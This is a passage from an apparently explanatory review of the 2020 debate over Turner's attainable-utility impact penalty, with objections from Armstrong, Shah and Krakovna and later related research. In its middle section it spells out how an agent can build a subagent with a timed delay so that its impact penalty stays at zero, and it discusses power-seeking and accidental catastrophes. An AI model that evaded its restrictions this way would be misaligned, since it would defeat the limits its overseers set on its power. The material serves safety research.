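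Now suppose that returns run from 0 to 1, that every plan the designers would call reasonable has a total penalty of at most P, and that every catastrophic plan has a penalty of at least 10P. Since no plan returns more than 1, a catastrophic plan can't beat doing nothing until λ falls below 0.1/P. If the best reasonable plan returns at least 0.3 more than the worst, it beats every inadequate plan as soon as λ is below 0.3/P. As the designers lower λ, the agent therefore settles on a reasonable plan well before a catastrophic one can beat doing nothing, and they can overshoot 0.3/P by a factor of three without disaster.

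For this, the designers need a lower limit on the ratio between the two kinds of penalty and a rough idea of how much the returns of reasonable plans differ. They don't need a list of the agent's possible plans or an estimate of how badly the reward function overrates a catastrophe. But the safety margin is itself a ratio, so a team that divided λ by ten each time could skip over it. Turner suggested measuring the starting point and the steps in very small units, such as the impact of making one paperclip.

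The theorems apply to any measure of impact under which catastrophic plans incur ten times the penalty of useful ones. Turner had not proved that equation 5 meets this condition, and he told one commenter that he didn't consider the equation safe for use in an artificial general intelligence.

### Harmless plans that take time

Several readers thought equation 5 would penalise too much. One described an agent that can get a reward of 1 at every step by repeating a single action, or can follow a longer sequence that gives no reward until the end, then a reward larger than the total from repeating the single action. The longer sequence might suit the task perfectly and require no extra resources. An agent with the auxiliary-reward penalty could well choose it, but an agent with equation 5 might keep repeating the single action.

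Another reader's example was a robot that earns reward for making paperclips and can do no more in the next step than move its arm towards some wire. Suppose its only job is to make one paperclip, worth 1, which takes two such moves. With γ = 0.9, the paperclip is worth 0.81 at the start. Each move brings the reward one step closer and incurs a penalty of 1.11λ, for a discounted total of 2.11λ. The robot will therefore stay still unless λ is below about 0.38. At the λ of 56 needed to prevent expansion in the factory, the paperclip would have to be worth about 146 before the robot reached for the wire. In this case the new denominator makes the problem nine times worse than it is under equation 3, although the first reader had wondered whether it might help.

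Turner first answered that the agent isn't literally short-sighted. It maximizes the discounted total over time, so it will take unrewarded steps when the eventual reward is large enough. He then conceded most of the point. He had intended the agent to carry out plans with its current resources and be penalized heavily only for acquiring more, like a walker who starts at 1,050 feet and may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400. He said Equation 5 doesn't capture this because it penalizes the agent for moving towards its objective. Over the preceding year he had come to think that penalizing an agent's average gain across many goals gives more sensible incentives than penalizing its gain on its own goal, though he still hoped someone might find a good way to penalize gain on its own goal.

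## Whether the revised penalty stops subagents and whether it measures power

Turner questioned why A would build a subagent, SA, to cancel every later penalty. SA would have to keep Q*_R(s,a) about equal to Q*_R(s,∅) for all of A's actions, so nothing A did could improve its prospects for R, which is A's goal. In a footnote, he allowed that A might build a subagent to smooth out small fluctuations in attainable utility, which also incur penalties, but he saw plenty of other ways to do that.

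A doesn't need any influence over R as long as SA is collecting R. Armstrong pointed out that once SA is running, A can still do nothing forever without a penalty. The own-reward penalty can therefore stop A only while A is building SA.

### A subagent with a built-in delay

Building SA would normally incur a large penalty. Suppose SA takes five turns to build and secures a prize worth 100 as soon as it starts work. With γ = 0.9, the plan is worth 100 × 0.9⁵, or 59.0, and one pause would lower that to 53.1. Each building step leaves A better able to get R than a pause would, so each incurs a penalty of 1.11λ. The discounted total is 4.55λ, and A gives up the plan if λ is above about 13.

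Armstrong found a schedule that avoids all of these penalties. A writes SA's program before assembling SA. If A finishes SA on turn N, SA holds A back for one turn and then starts to maximize R. If A finishes on turn N+1, SA starts maximizing R immediately. A commenter called Ofer had noticed the problem first, and Turner included Armstrong's version in an appendix to his post.

With N = 5, if A works without pausing, SA is ready on turn 5 and gets the prize on turn 6. If A pauses once, SA is ready on turn 6 and gets the prize immediately. Both plans are worth 100 × 0.9⁶, or 53.1, so no building step makes A better able to get R than a pause would, and the numerator of equation 5 is zero at every step. Installing the slow program incurs no penalty either, because a pause followed by a faster program would deliver the prize on the same turn. A therefore avoids the penalty with only a one-turn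 delay, provided that it can't rewrite the program halfway through.

In this exact example a pause loses nothing, so the denominator of equation 5 is also zero, and under Turner's rule for that case the agent does nothing. But Armstrong assumed only that building SA is close to optimal. If A can get some trivial reward on every turn it doesn't spend idle, a pause loses a little, so the denominator is positive and the penalty for building is still zero.

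Turner's bound, V*_R(s) ≥ V*_AUP(s), doesn't help here. It means A can collect at most V*_R after penalties, but equation 5 penalizes an increase in V*_R only relative to what it would be after a pause. While A builds, V*_R rises from 53.1 to 90 without any penalty, because it would have been just as high after a pause. A can also collect the full V*_R, since a plan with no penalties is worth as much under R_AUP as under R.

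### Turner's replies to Armstrong

Turner accepted the counterexample but disputed how much it mattered. He argued that the revision had closed many loopholes, so the next weak point was the exact way the formula measures inaction, and a better measurement might fix that too. He added that critics had repeatedly declared AUP doomed by problems that turned out to be design choices he could change. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success after n successes in a row at (n+1)/(n+2). For example, if five problems in a row had been fixed, the chance of fixing a sixth would be 6/7.

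That argument holds only to the extent that the new objection resembles the old ones. The problem Ofer and Armstrong raised had survived every change from equation 2 to equation 5, and Turner granted that this was some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder. He also basically agreed with Armstrong that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can in effect redefine V*. It isn't clear that a better measure of inaction would deal with that. Turner wondered whether some design could remove the incentive, but didn't propose one.

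A reader later suggested that the trouble came from treating the agent as separate from its environment. When an agent decides to restrict itself, the change is internal, and the penalty only covers changes in the outside world. Turner found this plausible and thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution, though he said he hadn't yet thought very hard about it.

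### The same penalty for every step of the best plan

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a separate objection, which applies even to an agent that plays no tricks. He considered a deterministic world in which the reward depends only on the current state, and an agent that follows the best plan for R and always has something better to do than nothing. If a is the best action in state s, then V*_R(s) = R(s) + γV*_R(s_a), while Q*_R(s,∅) = R(s) + γV*_R(s_∅). Subtracting one from the other gives

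V*_R(s) − Q*_R(s,∅) = γ · [V*_R(s_a) − V*_R(s_∅)]

The left side is the denominator of equation 5 and the bracket is its numerator, so the penalty is λ/γ at every step. Seizing a power station therefore gets the same penalty as picking up a pencil if each is the best next move.

Shah then added up these penalties over an endless plan and concluded that the total diverges, so the agent could never follow the best plan forever, whatever its task. His sum seems to omit discounting. The penalty is part of the reward at each step, so later penalties are discounted like any other reward, and from the second step on they total λ/(1 − γ), which is 10λ at γ = 0.9. A weaker version of his conclusion still holds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, those from the second step on total at most 9, so with any λ above 0.9 the agent does better to stop after one step than to follow the best plan forever.

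The factory from the previous section shows how much depends on Shah's assumption about reward. Steady work incurred no penalty there because it earned its reward at once, and equation 5 ignores immediate reward. If the factory instead pays one step later, when the goods exist, and the agent can't scrap it, all actions have the same immediate reward, so ignoring it makes no difference. Steady work is then worth 9 − 1.54λ, and expanding before working is worth 64.8 − 11.1λ. Both reach zero when λ is about 5.8. Below that value the agent expands, and above it the agent does nothing. No λ makes it work steadily, so a one-step delay in payment brings back the fault that equation 3 was meant to repair.

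Shah suspected that the odd denominator might be to blame, so he replaced it with a constant. He also assumed that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was, and that the agent never does worse than nothing. The penalty for moving from s_i to s_{i+1} is then λ[V*_R(s_{i+1}) − V*_R(s_i)]. When these penalties are discounted and summed, the agent ends up maximizing, apart from constants,

Σ γⁱ [R(s_i) − k·V*_R(s_i)], with k = λ(1 − γ)/γ

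Shah's own k lacks the division by γ, which doesn't affect his point. The agent is penalized in proportion to how good its state is for R. V*_R is high both when the agent has taken over a power station and when the paperclip is nearly finished. Shah thought this had more in common with satisficing, where an agent settles for a good enough result, or quantilization, where it picks at random from the best few per cent of actions. He would rather use one of those because they are simpler.

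### Gaining power compared with what

The algebra reflected a more general difficulty. Turner had defined impact as a change in how much an agent expects to be able to get. In a deterministic world, a perfect planner knows from the start everything it will collect, so its expectations never change as it carries out its plan. V*_R still rises in Armstrong's schedule, but only because the prize is getting closer.

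Turner extended the point to worlds that involve chance, where changes in a perfect planner's expectations average out to zero. He asked what the comparison is when such an agent seems to gain power, since in a sense it always had the power and observers have only just realized it. He still thought he had formalized power correctly, but he became more pessimistic about finding a clean formal version of "don't gain power", and suspected that people use a rough heuristic to judge when someone else is gaining power. Shah agreed and suggested looking at worlds with several agents, none of which can predict everything.

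This explains why the auxiliary-reward penalty had worked as well as it did. The agent isn't acting optimally for the auxiliary rewards, so its ability to collect them can change. Shah considered that ability a good proxy for power, failing only in very weird situations or when a capable agent is trying to defeat it. He thought the switch to the agent's own reward had lost most of this benefit, and described what remained as "optimize for R, but don't optimize for long-term R".

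Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a boss who tells a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month but threatens to fire him if he increases capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that the instruction makes sense only because the boss has named what is forbidden, and even then he couldn't tell what it covered. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and put off answering them. After they talked privately, he clarified that he was defending only the concept, and that its correctness should make people only mildly more optimistic about any implementation for superintelligent agents.

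### Victoria Krakovna's objections

Krakovna, who had devised relative reachability with her colleagues, argued that an impact penalty is needed only because the agent's reward, R, is not a good approximation of what people want. She therefore saw little reason why limiting the agent's ability to get R should protect anyone else's ability to get what they want. Random auxiliary rewards at least cover a range of outcomes that might matter to people.

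Turner's answer relied on the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which implies that keeping the agent from wanting power is enough. Shah replied that this works only if the penalty on R keeps the agent's power low, and he didn't believe it would unless it was so strong that the agent did nothing.

Krakovna and Turner also disagreed about ordinary side effects. Krakovna expected the revised agent to do badly in SafeLife. Turner agreed, but he thought SafeLife was the wrong test because it contains no other agents to take power from. Krakovna answered that if she cares only about the green patterns and the agent permanently destroys them all, it is "cold comfort" that the agent wasn't seeking power. Turner argued that power-seeking might be the main danger from superintelligent systems anyway, since a clever enough agent would realize that breaking vases gets it into trouble and would avoid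 doing so for as long as people have power over it.

Krakovna's best counterexample concerns an AI that gets reward for each new virus it designs in a laboratory. It accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic that kills most or all life on Earth. The own-reward penalty doesn't apply to the accident, because the accident doesn't help the AI design viruses, but it does apply to reading a biology textbook, which helps. Turner had already listed accidents as exceptions to his conjecture. Krakovna's example suggests that these exceptions could be a large part of the risk, because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world. The example also doesn't depend on a subagent or on any quirk of the formula.

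Krakovna also said that nobody had validated the new penalty experimentally. Turner objected, preferring "hasn't been thoroughly validated", but the off-switch level was the only test he had reported. Krakovna proposed an environment with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate, it does so and also takes over the world, or it does nothing. Designers would need to find a λ that produces the first outcome. She expected the agent to switch directly from the second outcome to the third as λ rises, as the factory agent does when payment comes a step late.

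Turner conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments that his preliminary equations didn't work as well as he would like. He still thought the equations closed some loopholes and exposed the main difficulties in penalizing power-seeking. For superintelligent agents, he remained slightly more optimistic about using the agent's own reward than about the alternatives. Krakovna found the equations useful for thinking about power-seeking, but each one had patched the faults of the previous one, and she suspected that more faults would be found.

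### What became of the proposal

Experiments in Armstrong's gridworlds might have settled some of this. Turner suggested the gridworlds as a project for a newcomer to AI safety, and Krakovna believed that Armstrong was already coding them, but no published results appear to exist. The abstract of Turner's June 2022 thesis covers AUP in gridworlds and the Game of Life, along with theorems about power-seeking, but mentions neither the own-reward penalty nor subagents.

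In a September 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner leaned toward thinking that there is no clean way to stop an agent that maximizes a utility function from wanting power. He gave some chance to finding a measure of the agent's ability to pursue its main goal that would penalize enormous increases in that ability but not making widgets. Even with a perfect measure, he would worry about competition. If λ sets how much impact an AI may have, many firms will each choose their own setting, and he expected one of them to allow too much. He considered it a more pressing problem that nobody could reliably train an agent to pursue any chosen goal.

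Turner later expanded that last worry into a criticism of his own earlier work. In a note added to the post on the revised penalty, he wrote that treating a reward function as the agent's goal is a misconception. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* explains that reward reinforces whatever computations led up to it during training, so a system has no particular reason to seize its reward button if training never reinforced thoughts about the button. This doesn't affect the mathematics of the 2020 debate, because everyone in it assumed an agent that maximizes its reward. It is a more serious problem for real systems. Turner had chosen R for the penalty because he took it to be the agent's goal. If training produces an agent with a different goal, R is just another auxiliary reward, and the agent may be able to gain power without any change in V*_R.

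In 2024 Turner wrote that his work on low impact hadn't yet mattered for advanced AI. He thought a version of AUP might one day get agents based on language models to check with their users before drastic actions, though asking them to check might work just as well. Krakovna had also moved on from impact measures by then, and thought they were useful mainly for clearing up confusion. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review that cites Armstrong's illustrated post, found many unsolved problems even in defining low impact.

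Researchers who have since taken up AUP have gone back to measuring many things other than the agent's task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents by replacing attainable utilities with scores from several overseers. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a proposal first posted in 2025, gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and finally doing the task. The fourth uses a version of AUP for agents that can't observe the whole state of the world. For each of k auxiliary measures u_i, running from 0 to 1, the agent compares the value it expects after its action with the value it expects after one step of doing nothing:

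penalty = (1/k) · Σ |E_∅[u_i] − E_a[u_i]|

One suggested measure is whether the agent's own values are unchanged. The formula compares what the agent expects to be true after one step. It contains no V*, so a subagent can't manipulate that term by promising to react in a certain way. But it keeps the stepwise inaction baseline, so the next comparison doesn't count anything the agent has already set in motion.

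Nayebi doesn't rely on the penalty to control subagents. His model has a separate "spawn" action for creating them, and every agent created this way must inherit all five goals. Given this condition, he proves a bound on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, even if it has learned its goals imperfectly. This addresses the case that Armstrong worried about most, a powerful SA without A's restrictions, but only when the model represents creating the subagent as a spawn action. Armstrong's robot, however, assembled SA from loose parts with ordinary movements. Nayebi's main protection against that would be the first goal, which requires the agent to wait for a human to approve each action, and the human would have to understand what the parts were for. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that someone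 has tampered with will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Researchers still disagree about how to define power. Turner's later theorems define it as an agent's average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also combines many goals, but it measures the power of people. Turner had said that this approach raised problems he didn't know how to solve. The paper rates a person's ability to achieve each goal from 0 to 1, and its axioms require applying an exponent greater than 1 to each rating before combining them. If the exponent is 2 and the squared ratings are added, someone with ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 for two goals scores 0.82, while someone with 0.5 for both scores 0.5. A person who can reliably achieve one goal therefore counts as more powerful than a person with an even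 chance of achieving each of two.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) rejects any measure that depends on a distribution over goals, and treats that dependence as the known weak point of theorems like Turner's. It also requires a measure of power to track an agent's ability to change outcomes, regardless of how valuable the reachable outcomes already are. V*_R fails this second requirement because, once Armstrong's SA is running, A's attainable utility for R is close to its maximum even though A may no longer be able to change anything.
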